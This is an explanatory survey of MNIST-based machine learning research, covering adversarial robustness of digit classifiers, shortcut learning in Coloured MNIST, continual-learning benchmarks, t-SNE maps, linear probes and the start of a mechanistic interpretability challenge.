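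The group also examined its robust network and found that the first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter only scales each pixel and subtracts a constant, and the unit's non-linear function then sets everything below a threshold to 0. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either blank (0) or full ink (1). An attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a full one to no less than 0.7, so a threshold between those values undoes the attack almost completely.

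Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, argued that the success on MNIST was largely due to this property of the pixels. They attacked several models in many ways and recorded the smallest change that fooled each model on each image. They measured changes by the most any one pixel changed, by total size (the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes), and by the number of pixels changed. The table gives the median of these smallest changes over the test images, so a higher number means a more robust model.

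| Model | Largest change to one pixel | Total size | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
| The same, with pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Mądry's robust network | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |
| ABS | 0.23 | 2.3 | 22 |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 | 1.3 | 36 |

Rounding the pixels gave an ordinary network the same median as adversarial training on the first measure. Rounding does not explain all of the robustness of Mądry's network, since at a budget of exactly 0.3 the rounded network got 64% right and Mądry's got 88%. Mądry's group had also tried to build thresholds and similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and the group's attack fooled that network on every test image. Mądry's adversarially trained network was barely better than an ordinary one on the total size of the change, and worse on the number of pixels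 changed. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the test images, because a threshold does not help against an attacker who can turn a blank pixel fully black.

The result for total size also depended on the attack. According to Schott and colleagues, Mądry's group reported a median above 5, but an attack that uses only the network's final answers, without gradients, brought it down to 1.4. At a per-pixel budget of 0.3, which Mądry's group had trained for, its network beat Binary ABS by 88% to 77%, but at 0.35 the order would have reversed.

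### Classifying a digit by drawing it

ABS, the model that Schott's group proposed instead, stands for "analysis by synthesis". It has a separate generative model for each digit, trained only on images of that digit. The model for 3s takes a short list of numbers, *z*, and draws a 3 from it; different lists give different slants and curves. To classify an image *x*, ABS searches for the *z* from which each of the ten models draws the closest match, and gives each digit a score:

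score for digit c = − ‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty(z) + constant

The first term measures the distance between the drawing G_c(z) and the image, and σ sets how much that distance counts. The penalty grows as the list z becomes less typical for the model. For each model, the search tries 8,000 random lists and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The predicted digit is the one with the highest score.

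Moving an image by a certain distance changes its distance from any drawing by at most that much, so a small change can have only a limited effect on the scores. Schott and his coauthors therefore calculated, for each image, a distance within which no attack can succeed. It averaged 0.69, measured as the total size of the change. Their attacks succeeded at a median of 2.3, so the true limit probably lies between the two. Binary ABS also rounds the pixels to 0 or 1.

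The images that fool ABS often look like something between two digits, so a person might hesitate over them too. ABS gives no confident answer to an image that resembles no digit, because it adds a small constant to every exponentiated score, which pulls the probabilities towards one tenth each. Schott's group easily made meaningless patterns that both an ordinary network and Mądry's labelled as 1s with more than 90% confidence.

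The group acknowledged that attackers cannot easily compute gradients through ABS's search, which might make it look more robust than it is, so they designed an attack specifically for ABS and promised to release the trained model for others to attack. ABS classified only 54% of images correctly in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10. It also needs another generative model for each additional class.

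Mu and Gilmer tested both defences on their corrupted digits. These are some of their accuracies:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained (Mądry's method) | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Extra brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 98.1% |
| Random black and white pixels | 95.2% | 57.5% | 97.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 52.1% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 24.4% |
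| Outlines only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 62.8% |
| Average over all copies | 91.2% | 80.1% | 82.5% |

Thresholds probably explain the results in the middle column. Extra brightness raises the pixel values of the blank background, and once they pass the threshold the network treats the background as ink. ABS handles brightness well, but none of its ten models can generate an inverted stripe. The adversarially trained network also had a different design from the ordinary one, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the 50-point gap on brightness is too large for that to matter much.

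Mu and Gilmer's other summary figure exaggerates the difference. It is a model's drop in accuracy on each corruption divided by the ordinary network's drop, averaged over the corruptions and expressed as a percentage, so the ordinary network scores 100 and the adversarially trained one 449. About 40% of the 449 comes from brightness, where the ratio is very large because the ordinary network lost only 1.9 points.

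Robustness is also unusually easy to achieve on MNIST. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three kinds of network and found that the versions trained on MNIST withstood attacks better than those trained on CIFAR-10, apart from one tie early in training. In 2026, failing at a perturbation budget of 0.3 is still a quick sign that a defence does not work, but a defence may pass simply by thresholding pixel values.

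### A colour that predicts the label

Unlike the two previous tests, the one in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) changes which parts of an image are useful during training. The most useful feature in its training data is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label there but not in general.

Their Coloured MNIST has two labels, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9. The program that builds the dataset flips each label with a probability of 25%, then colours the digit red or green according to the resulting label, except that it gives some digits the wrong colour. These make up 20% of the digits in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set. The paper calls each set an environment.

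Because of the label noise, a classifier that uses only shape can match just 75% of the labels in training and in the test, even if it never misreads a digit. Colour matches 80% of the labels in one training environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85%, but only 10% in the test. When colour and shape indicate different labels in the training data, colour matches the label about 65% of the time. A classifier that minimises its training error should therefore always follow colour.

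| Classifier | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone, read perfectly (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network trained in the ordinary way scored higher on its training data than it could have using colour alone, so it must also have memorised some of the noisy labels. Its test accuracy was 17.1%, far worse than guessing.

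Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the remedy that Arjovsky and his coauthors proposed, uses the difference between the two training environments. A network that goes by colour should be 80% confident in the first and 90% confident in the second, so no single setting suits both. One that goes by shape should be 75% confident in both. IRM adds a penalty to the loss in each environment:

loss + λ × (slope of the loss as the network's output is multiplied by w, at w = 1)²

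Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes a network if making all its answers slightly more or less confident would lower the loss in any training environment. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages reliance on colour but not on shape. IRM reached 66.9% in the test, six points below a network that saw no colour.

The result depends heavily on how researchers choose the method's many settings, including λ. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a rival method, reports that the original settings came from a random search over 50 combinations and included a λ of about 91,000. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each of nine methods, including IRM and ordinary training, and chose among the combinations in three ways. Each figure below is an average over three experiments, each with a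 different environment held back as the test, so it is not comparable with the 17.1% above.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One whole training environment at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers chose settings using the test environment, which they would not have in real use. Held-out images from the training environments have the same misleading colours, so choosing settings on them favours the networks that rely most on colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also coauthored the IRM paper, conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. When they chose settings the same way for every method, none of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than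 a point on average across the seven datasets.

IRM also did poorly on other variations of Coloured MNIST. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made colour the reliable feature and the digit the unreliable one, and the practical version of IRM failed most clearly there. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on its own coloured digits, divided into environments in two different ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either case, whereas a classifier given grey images "worked perfectly".

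Removing the colour would solve the problem, but it requires knowing that colour is the shortcut. The people who build such a test know this, but someone training a classifier on hospital scans may not know what the shortcut is. Coloured MNIST can also mislead because some of its labels are deliberately flipped. Without the flipped labels, shape would predict every training label and colour would not, so an ordinary network would have good reason to use shape. The test therefore provides little evidence about shortcuts that are easier to learn than the real feature but no more predictive.

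### Textured digits in 2026

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied shortcuts with textures instead of colours and varied how reliable the shortcut was. The researchers used a smaller set of handwritten digits than MNIST, included in the software library scikit-learn, and filled the strokes with ten textures, one for each digit. They trained a linear probe to name the digit from each of ten fixed image representations, which came from raw pixels, two networks with random weights and seven pretrained networks. The texture matched the digit in a set share of the probe's training images.

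The probe was then tested in two ways. In one test, textures and digits matched as often as in training. In the other, they always conflicted, so a 3 might have the texture of an 8. The table gives averages over the ten representations and five runs.

| Texture matches the digit in training | Accuracy, same match rate | Accuracy, conflicting texture | Answers that follow the conflicting texture |
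|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 75% | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

The ordinary score rises from row to row, while the network gets much worse at recognising digits against a misleading texture. Degrading the images did not solve the problem. With a perfectly matching texture and degraded input, accuracy on conflicting images was still only 0.038.

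In the last row, texture and shape both predict every training label, so the probe cannot learn from the data which of them the experimenters mean by "digit", and it uses the one that is easier to separate. The rows at 50% and 75% are more informative, because shape is the better predictor there and the probe still follows the texture in 17% and 31% of the conflicts. Park and colleagues also stress that the probes show how easily a classifier can pick up a shortcut from fixed representations, not how the pretrained networks learned those representations.

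They also trained whole networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with textures laid over them. Networks first trained with uninformative textures correctly classified 30.5% of images whose textures conflicted with their content. One pass through data with a highly predictive texture cut that to 4.7%, and by 48 passes it was zero. Training without the shortcut therefore gave no lasting protection. The experiments started with artificial shapes, moved to digits, and then used the photographs to test whether the pattern held beyond such simple images.

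### Learning the digits in instalments

Continual learning means training one network on a series of tasks without going back to the data from earlier ones. For example, a hospital may have to delete old patient records but want to keep what its system learned from them. Neural networks tend to lose their ability to do the earlier tasks, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers use two altered versions of MNIST to measure this forgetting.

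In Permuted MNIST, the first task is ordinary MNIST, and each later task uses the same digits with the pixels of every image rearranged in one new random order. Split MNIST leaves the images unchanged and divides the digits into five tasks: telling 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 from 9. In both, the researcher trains the network on the tasks in order, then tests it on all of them.

Split MNIST tests different things depending on what information the network has about each image. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) distinguishes three versions of the test.

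| Version | What the network must answer about a 3 |
|---|---|
| Task known | This is a 2 or a 3; which is it? |
| Task unknown, two answers | Is it the first or the second digit of its pair? |
| Task unknown, ten answers | Which digit is it? |

Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, showed how much this choice matters. Some methods protect old knowledge by making important weights harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known example, trains on the new task with an added penalty:

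loss on the new task + (c/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

Fᵢ estimates how important weight *i* was to the earlier tasks, and *c* sets the strength of the protection. Variational continual learning (VCL) does something similar with probability distributions over the weights. Replay methods instead train a second network to generate imitations of the old digits and mix these with the new ones.

When the network was told at test time which two digits to choose between, all the methods did well. When it had to choose among all ten, EWC and plain VCL got only the latest task right, or about 20% of the digits after five tasks, while replay was nearly perfect. VCL did better when it could keep 40 old images from each task, but Farquhar and Gal traced the improvement to the stored images. Limiting the choice to two digits hid the failure because a network that has just learned 6 and 7 may call a 1 a 7,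 but cannot do so if it can only answer 0 or 1.

A user who knew the task in advance could train a separate classifier for each task, so this version removes most of the reason for continual learning. Farquhar and Gal also repeated the experiments on Fashion-MNIST. Scores were lower on these harder images, but the tests that had failed to show the differences between methods on digits still failed to show them.

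Permuted MNIST is a misleading test of forgetting because its tasks are too unlike each other. New situations usually resemble old ones, and a network confuses them. A shuffled digit resembles nothing the network has seen, so the network starts the new task unsure instead of confidently wrong. Farquhar and Gal compare the shuffling to randomly rewiring every sensor on a Mars rover whenever it reaches new ground. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the criticism in nearly the same words and measures the difference with entropy, which is zero when a network is certain and grows as its probabilities spread out. At the second task, the average entropy was 0.45 on permuted MNIST and 0.003 on split MNIST.

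Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the shuffled digits of permuted MNIST in 2013 to test whether a network learns general concepts of the digits that it can reconnect to new pixel positions, and found no sign that it does. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) observed that researchers had widely adopted permuted MNIST for continual learning despite criticism that it causes less forgetting. Nearly every method proposed by then had done well on it, so a good result there is weak evidence for a new method in 2026.

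Farquhar and Gal recommend split MNIST, with all ten digits as possible answers, as a first test that a method should pass before researchers try it on harder data. Speed also matters. Their replay method was accurate but slow in every configuration they tried, while VCL was fast but never accurate.

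## Reading digits out of a network's hidden layers

Researchers can find a network's weaknesses by altering digits and checking only its answers, but Mądry's group had to look inside its robust network to learn why attacks on it failed. Other researchers start with the hidden layers, studying their activations when the network is shown ordinary digits, whose labels are rarely in doubt.

### Maps of a layer

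A hidden layer with 256 units represents each digit as a point in 256 dimensions, which cannot be plotted directly. A map replaces the 256 numbers with two, so that each image becomes a dot on a page, coloured by its label. The simplest maps use principal component analysis, which finds the two weighted sums of the activations that preserve the most variation. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, drew such maps for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The 4s and 9s overlapped in both layers before training and formed separate groups afterward.

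Two weighted sums often cannot separate all ten digits. In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) instead used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Their encoder passed the 784 pixels through layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units to a layer of only two, and a decoder with the same layer sizes in reverse produced the output image. The loss compares this image with the input, so training needs no labels. The two activations in the middle layer are the image's code. When plotted, these codes separated the digits much better than the first two principal components did. The decoder can also turn any pair of numbers into an image, so a researcher can see what lies between two digits.

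The best-known maps come from t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It has no decoder. It moves the dots around the page until each image has roughly the same neighbours there as in the original space. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how it does this. For images *i* and *j*, with activations (or pixels) xᵢ and xⱼ, the program first computes a similarity:

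p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / (the same expression summed over all images other than *i*)

The program chooses σᵢ separately for each image, so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, called the perplexity. The program then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and scales the results so that they add up to 1 over all pairs, which gives a single similarity P for each pair. On the page, the similarity Q of two dots at distance *d* is 1/(1 + d²), divided by the total over all pairs. Gradient descent moves the dots to minimise

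the sum over all pairs of P × log(P/Q)

A pair with a large P and a small Q adds a lot to this sum, so close neighbours tend to stay together. A pair with a tiny P adds almost nothing directly, so putting two very different images side by side increases the sum only slightly. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes this failure, in which points far apart in the data end up close together in the plot.

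The two formulas also fall off at different rates, which widens the gaps between groups. Ignoring the totals, an image at a distance of 1σ has a similarity of 0.61, and one at 3σ has a similarity of 0.011. To match those values on the map, their dots must lie 0.8 and 9.4 units away. An image three times as far away in the data is placed about twelve times as far away on the map.

Bergam and his coauthors proved that the gaps in a t-SNE map are a poor guide to how well separated the groups really are. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the data multiplies each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels and the map does not change. For example, suppose two images lie at distances of 1 and 2 from a third. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes theirs from 1 and 4 to 101 and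 104, so the new distances are 10.05 and 10.20. The second image is now only 1.5% farther away than the first, yet t-SNE draws the same map. Bergam and his coauthors used this method on measurements of 2,638 cells to build an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters and a practically identical map.

They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as lying very far from all the rest. In their experiments, distant outliers often joined a cluster, so an illegible scrawl could easily appear among the 8s. On high-dimensional data with two clusters, adding a single point at the average of the data destroyed both clusters on the map. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that the method can produce clusters that are not in the data and that its settings strongly affect the result. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), the relative positions and sizes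 of clusters on maps made by t-SNE or the similar method UMAP need not match those in the original space.

MNIST's labels let researchers check a t-SNE plot in a way that most users of t-SNE cannot. If ten clusters appear and nearly every point in each cluster has the same label, the grouping is real, because t-SNE does not use the labels. The plot is still poor evidence for anything finer. For example, even if the clusters of 4s and 9s touch, the network may not represent 4s as closer to 9s than to 7s. Researchers can test that by measuring distances in the layer itself.

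### Linear probes

A linear probe gives a number for each layer, which is easier to compare than a picture. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the procedure:

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing in the later steps can change its weights.
2. Run the training images through it and record the activations *h* of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the labels from *h*.
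4. Measure its error on images that it did not train on.
5. Repeat for every layer and plot the error against depth.

The training in step 3 is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor solution, and two researchers who probe the same layer should get nearly the same result.

A network computes each layer from the one before, so no layer can contain more information about the label than the pixels do. Error still falls with depth because later layers make that information easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio measure this ease of use rather than the amount of information. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as a table of numbers. Both contain the same information, but a person who had to run from the lion could use only the photograph.

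They tested the method on a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, placing probes before and after every operation. In the trained network, the probes' error fell at almost every step from the pixels to the output. Before training, when the network's weights were random, the error fell from 8% at the pixels to 2%.

Given the second result, if a probe reads the digit correctly from a trained layer 98% of the time, that score is no evidence that training taught the network anything, because probes on random layers also score 98%. Guessing would score only 10%, but a probe on the pixels alone scores about 92%.

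Random layers can help because a random filter followed by a non-linear function produces a quantity that is not a weighted sum of pixels, and a layer gives the probe thousands of these to combine. The largest drop in error came at the network's first non-linear function. But random layers can also increase the probe's error. When Alain and Bengio passed artificial data with two easily separable classes through 32 untrained, fully connected layers, the error rose from nearly zero towards 50%, which is chance level for two classes. A fair test therefore compares the trained network with an untrained copy, probed at the same layer, as well as with the raw pixels.

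A probe can also score below the raw-pixel baseline. In *Tversky Neural Networks*, Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) froze a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained only a new final layer on MNIST.

| Input to the linear classifier | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | about 92% |
| Layers of a small convolutional network with random weights | about 98% |
| Frozen ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 57.4% |

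The linear classifier's 57.4% accuracy on the network's features is nearly six times better than guessing, but the classifier would have done much better without the network. When Doumbouya and colleagues continued training the whole network instead of only its last layer, accuracy rose to 99.2%, so the design can handle digits. How they prepared the small grey images for a network made for photographs, and how they trained the new layer, may explain part of the low score.

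Probes also help find faults. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately impractical MNIST network with 128 layers and a shortcut connection from the pixels to layer 64. They hoped that training would first use the upper half and later bring in the rest. The probes showed that the network ignored layers 1 to 63 even after long training, which nobody could have told from its test error.

### Single units and directions

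A probe combines all the units in a layer, but for years researchers had studied units one by one, looking for the images that activated a unit most strongly and trying to name what these had in common. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) did this for a convolutional network trained on MNIST, using the 10,000 test images. One unit responded most strongly to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and another to digits with a straight diagonal stroke.

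They then repeated the search with random directions. For a direction **v**, a list with one number for each unit, they ranked the images by

**v** · *h* = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

A single unit is the special case in which one entry of **v** is 1 and the rest are 0. The random directions gave groups of digits that looked just as coherent as those for single units. One picked out digits with a loop at the lower left, and another those with a round stroke at the top. The result was the same for a network trained on ImageNet, where one random direction picked out white dogs.

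Szegedy and colleagues concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" holds the meaningful information in a network's upper layers. If that is right, someone who names a layer's units one by one is describing an arbitrary set of axes. One argument for this is that rotating the activations and the next layer's weights in the same way leaves every weighted sum unchanged, so nothing in the next layer's arithmetic favours a single unit over a mixture of several.

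The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Szegedy's group judged the coherence by eye and did not report how many directions gave sensible groups. If similar digits have similar activations, the images that score highest on almost any direction will resemble one another, so a coherent group does not prove that the network uses that direction. The method also looks only at the highest-scoring images, and Szegedy and his coauthors acknowledged that this kind of analysis does not explain what happens on the rest of the inputs.

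The rotation argument is also incomplete, because the non-linear function acts on each unit separately and gives different results if the activations are rotated first. Training may therefore align some features with individual units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested for this alignment in networks trained on photographs by comparing what each unit responded to with labelled objects, parts and textures. Rotating a layer at random left the network's accuracy unchanged, but far fewer units matched a labelled concept.

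Many researchers now think that features are directions and that only some of them line up with single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed in very small networks that a layer can store more features than it has units if few of them are active at once. The features then lie along overlapping directions, and a single unit responds to several unrelated things. One of the MNIST units in Szegedy's 2013 paper responded to either a round stroke at the top or a straight one at the bottom. This could be an early example of such a mixture, or it could be a single feature, since many 9s have both strokes. Szegedy's paper was therefore right that researchers should look beyond single units, but random directions cannot replace the ones a network has learned. In larger vision models, some researchers now look for directions that digits share with other kinds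 of image.

### A series of images from 4 to 9

All these methods use digits that clearly belong to one class. Psychologists, by contrast, have long tested people with series of stimuli that change in equal steps from one category to another, such as from one speech sound to another. People usually find it easier to tell apart two neighbouring stimuli on opposite sides of the category boundary than two within the same category, a pattern called categorical perception.

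Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, ran this kind of experiment on a network trained on all ten MNIST digits. They used a series of images running from a 4 to a 9, two digits that networks often confuse. To make the series, they trained an autoencoder on MNIST, encoded a 4 and a 9 from the test set, moved in equal steps from one code to the other and decoded each step. This gave 31 images in which the 4 gradually turns into a 9, and every image in between looks like something a person might write. Averaging the pixels of the two images would instead have shown two faint digits on top of each other.

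The network had two hidden layers of 256 units. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal added random noise to the second one, with a variance proportional to each unit's activation, as in many real neurons. They then measured how well the noisy activations **r** distinguish neighbouring images in the series. If x is the position along the series, the measure is the neural Fisher information:

F(x) = − average over **r** of [ ∂² log P(**r**|x) / ∂x² ]

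P(**r**|x) is the probability that the image at x produces the activations **r**. A large F(x) means that this probability drops sharply if we assume a slightly wrong position, so we can estimate the position precisely from the activations. No unbiased estimate of x from the activations can have a variance below 1/F(x).

Because the noise in different units is independent, their contributions add up, and each unit contributes approximately

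(slope of its average activation along the series)² / (variance of its noise)

Let x run from 0 at the 4 to 1 at the 9, with neighbouring images 1/30 apart. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and its activation rises at a rate of 3 per unit of x. It then rises by 0.1 from one image to the next, which is one standard deviation of the noise. Its Fisher information is about 3²/0.1² = 900. The discriminability of two neighbouring images, which psychologists write as d′, is the distance between them times the square root of the Fisher information, or 30/30 = 1. Nine such units would have a total Fisher information of 8,100 and a d′ of 3. A unit that is strongly active but does not change along the series adds nothing to the total.

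Averaged over ten training runs, the trained network's Fisher information had a clear peak near the point where its answer changed from 4 to 9. The untrained network had no such peak. After training, a step of the same size along the series therefore moved the activations much more near the boundary than in the middle of the 4s or the 9s, which is what "learning stretches the space near a boundary" means. The same networks behaved the same way on a series from a 1 to a 7, and so did a network with four hidden layers.

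Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also derived why this should happen. They defined a second quantity, the categorical Fisher information, which measures how quickly the probability of each label changes along the series. For two categories, if p is the probability that the image is a 9 and p′ is its slope, it equals p′²/(p(1 − p)). It is close to zero among the clear 4s, where a small step does not affect the answer, and large near the boundary. In a wide layer with little noise, the information about the category that the layer loses to noise is approximately

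½ × the average of (categorical Fisher information / neural Fisher information)

To keep the loss small, the network has to be sensitive where the category is changing. Extra sensitivity among the clear 4s barely reduces the loss, since the numerator there is already near zero. The derivation assumes that the network has adapted to the true distribution of the data. A real network learns from a finite sample, but the trained networks still behaved as expected from the derivation.

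The peak in sensitivity need not fall exactly on the category boundary. If one category varies more than the other, the peak shifts into the more varied one. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found this shift to be small in most realistic cases.

Equal steps in an autoencoder's code may not produce equal changes in the image, and this alone could have caused the peak. If the top of the 4 closes suddenly halfway through the series, the pixels change most there, and any network would respond most strongly there. The untrained network controls for this. In the earlier paper, *Categorical Perception*, the distance between activations for neighbouring images was rather flat along a 4-to-9 series before training and peaked at the boundary afterwards, so the peak came from learning. That paper used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of activations, because Fisher information is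 hard to compute in deep networks. The 2025 study computed both, and they agreed almost exactly up to a constant factor.

The earlier paper also averaged over many series between different digits, in a network with three hidden layers. The peak appeared in all three layers and was more pronounced in deeper ones. In a convolutional network, the first layer separated the digits no better after training than before, which suggests that its features are general and would suit many kinds of image.

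Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) independently found the same stretching by a different method. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, they calculated how much a layer enlarges a tiny region of the input space around each image. They proved that in a very wide layer with random weights, the enlargement depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so before training it does not depend on where the class boundaries are. After training, small networks on two-dimensional problems and deep residual networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 enlarged the regions near the boundaries between classes. They point out that a correct classifier's output must, in a sense, change fastest at its boundaries. Hidden layers don't have to stretch the input there, so it is more informative when they do.

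A series from 4 to 9 is only one path through a space of 784 dimensions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured boundaries directly in the space of input images and found that they lie close to the images throughout large, continuous regions. How a network was trained affected the distance and curvature of its boundaries much more than its architecture or test accuracy did. Two networks with the same MNIST score could therefore have different boundaries, and a single series of images might miss the difference.

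### Easy and hard pairs of digits

A series like this one keeps the network fixed and varies the image. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, damaged the network instead, to find out whether learning a hard distinction leaves it in a different state from learning an easy one. Using a standard measure of visual similarity, they picked the least similar pair of digits, 0 and 7, and the most similar, 7 and 9. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on each pair, 100 times with different random starting weights, and then altered the weights in five ways without any retraining:

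| Alteration | What they did to the weights |
|---|---|
| Pruning | Deleted the weights closest to zero |
| Binarising | Replaced every weight with +1 or −1, according to its sign |
| Noise | Added a random number to each weight |
| Sign flipping | Reversed the sign of the weights closest to zero |
| Rewiring | Shuffled the connections, keeping some of their properties |

Both kinds of network classified their digits well before their weights were binarised. Binarising had little effect on the networks for 0 and 7, but it reduced the accuracy of those for 7 and 9 to chance.

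Binarising gives a weight of 0.01 the same magnitude as a weight of 0.9, so the tiny weights, most of whose signs mean little, contribute as much as the important ones. Three of the other alterations support this explanation. When Jankowski and colleagues pruned the small weights before binarising, accuracy on 7 and 9 recovered sharply at a certain level of pruning, and at some levels it was higher than that of the original network pruned to the same extent. Accuracy also improved when they added a moderate amount of noise before binarising, or flipped the signs of some of the smallest weights. Both changes disturb the signs of the small weights but not those of the large ones.

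The rewiring experiments tested how much the exact sizes of the weights matter. On the easy pair, 0 and 7, the networks stayed accurate when the sizes were shuffled but every connection kept its sign. Accuracy fell to chance when the shuffling kept each unit's number of positive and negative connections but changed which connections were which. The pattern of signs therefore holds most of what the networks learned about telling 0 from 7, while telling 7 from 9 also requires the sizes.

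Jankowski's group proposed the loss of accuracy after binarising as a general measure of how hard a task is, since it needs no images and works for any network with fully connected layers. They measured it for all 45 pairs of digits. Before binarising, their networks classified every pair with more than 98% accuracy. Telling 0 from 3 was among the easiest tasks, and telling 1 from 7 was among the hardest, with accuracy falling to about 50%. Ranking the pairs by the loss after binarising gave almost the same order as ranking them by the loss after rewiring, with a correlation of 0.96.

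That correlation is weak evidence that either measure tracks difficulty. Both damage the sizes of the weights and spare their signs, so they should agree whether or not they measure difficulty. The pair 1 and 7 also gives reason for doubt, because by Hajnal's test it is easier than 7 and 9 (a linear boundary separates only the first pair), yet binarising ruins the networks for both pairs. The measure seems to capture how finely the trained weights have to be balanced, which is related to difficulty but not the same.

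### What a readable property shows about use

The random network on which a linear probe reached 98% accuracy is also the clearest case of information that a researcher can read but the network does not use. Its output weights were random too, so its own predictions would have been no better than chance. A probe's accuracy depends on both the layer and the classifier the researcher trained, and the rest of the network may do something quite different with the same activations.

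For the last hidden layer, we can calculate how many dimensions are available for such unused properties. In the network with 300 hidden units and ten outputs, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the ten logits, and nine directions in the layer are enough to determine those differences. Moving the activations along any of the 291 dimensions perpendicular to those nine changes no probability. If the slant of a digit lay along one of these 291, a probe could measure it perfectly even though it had no influence on the network's answer.

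A network may use a property that a probe fails to find. Linear probes on the early layers of the trained MNIST network made more mistakes than the full network did, even though all the information the network used to classify a digit passed through those layers. Later layers can combine activations in ways that a linear probe cannot.

To test whether a network uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activations along it and run the rest of the network. If pushing the activations of a 4 along a probe's direction for "9" raises the logit for 9, the later layers respond to that direction. The natural control is a push of the same length in a random direction, because a large enough push in any direction may disturb the output. The altered activations may also be ones that no real digit would produce, so smaller pushes give better evidence. In a small network, researchers can also look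 for the directions it uses by analyzing its weights, for instance with eigenvectors, without showing it any digits.

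## Taking apart a small network trained on digits

A linear probe or a map can show that a layer separates the 4s from the 9s, but not what rule the network uses to reach its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that rule in the network's weights and activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Digits are convenient for this because a researcher can train a network on a made-up rule and later compare that rule with whatever someone else recovers.

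### A secret rule for labelling digits

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a puzzle in February 2023. Casper invented a rule that gives every MNIST image one of two labels, 0 or 1, trained a small convolutional network on those labels, and published the network without the rule. The network matched the secret labels on 95.58% of the test images. To win, a solver had to state the rule and explain how the network computes it. Casper hinted that the rule fits in one sentence and that a particular image of a handwritten 1 might help.

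Casper explained in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the challenges were meant to give researchers puzzles set by someone else. Researchers in the field mostly chose their own networks and tasks, often ones they already expected to be able to explain.

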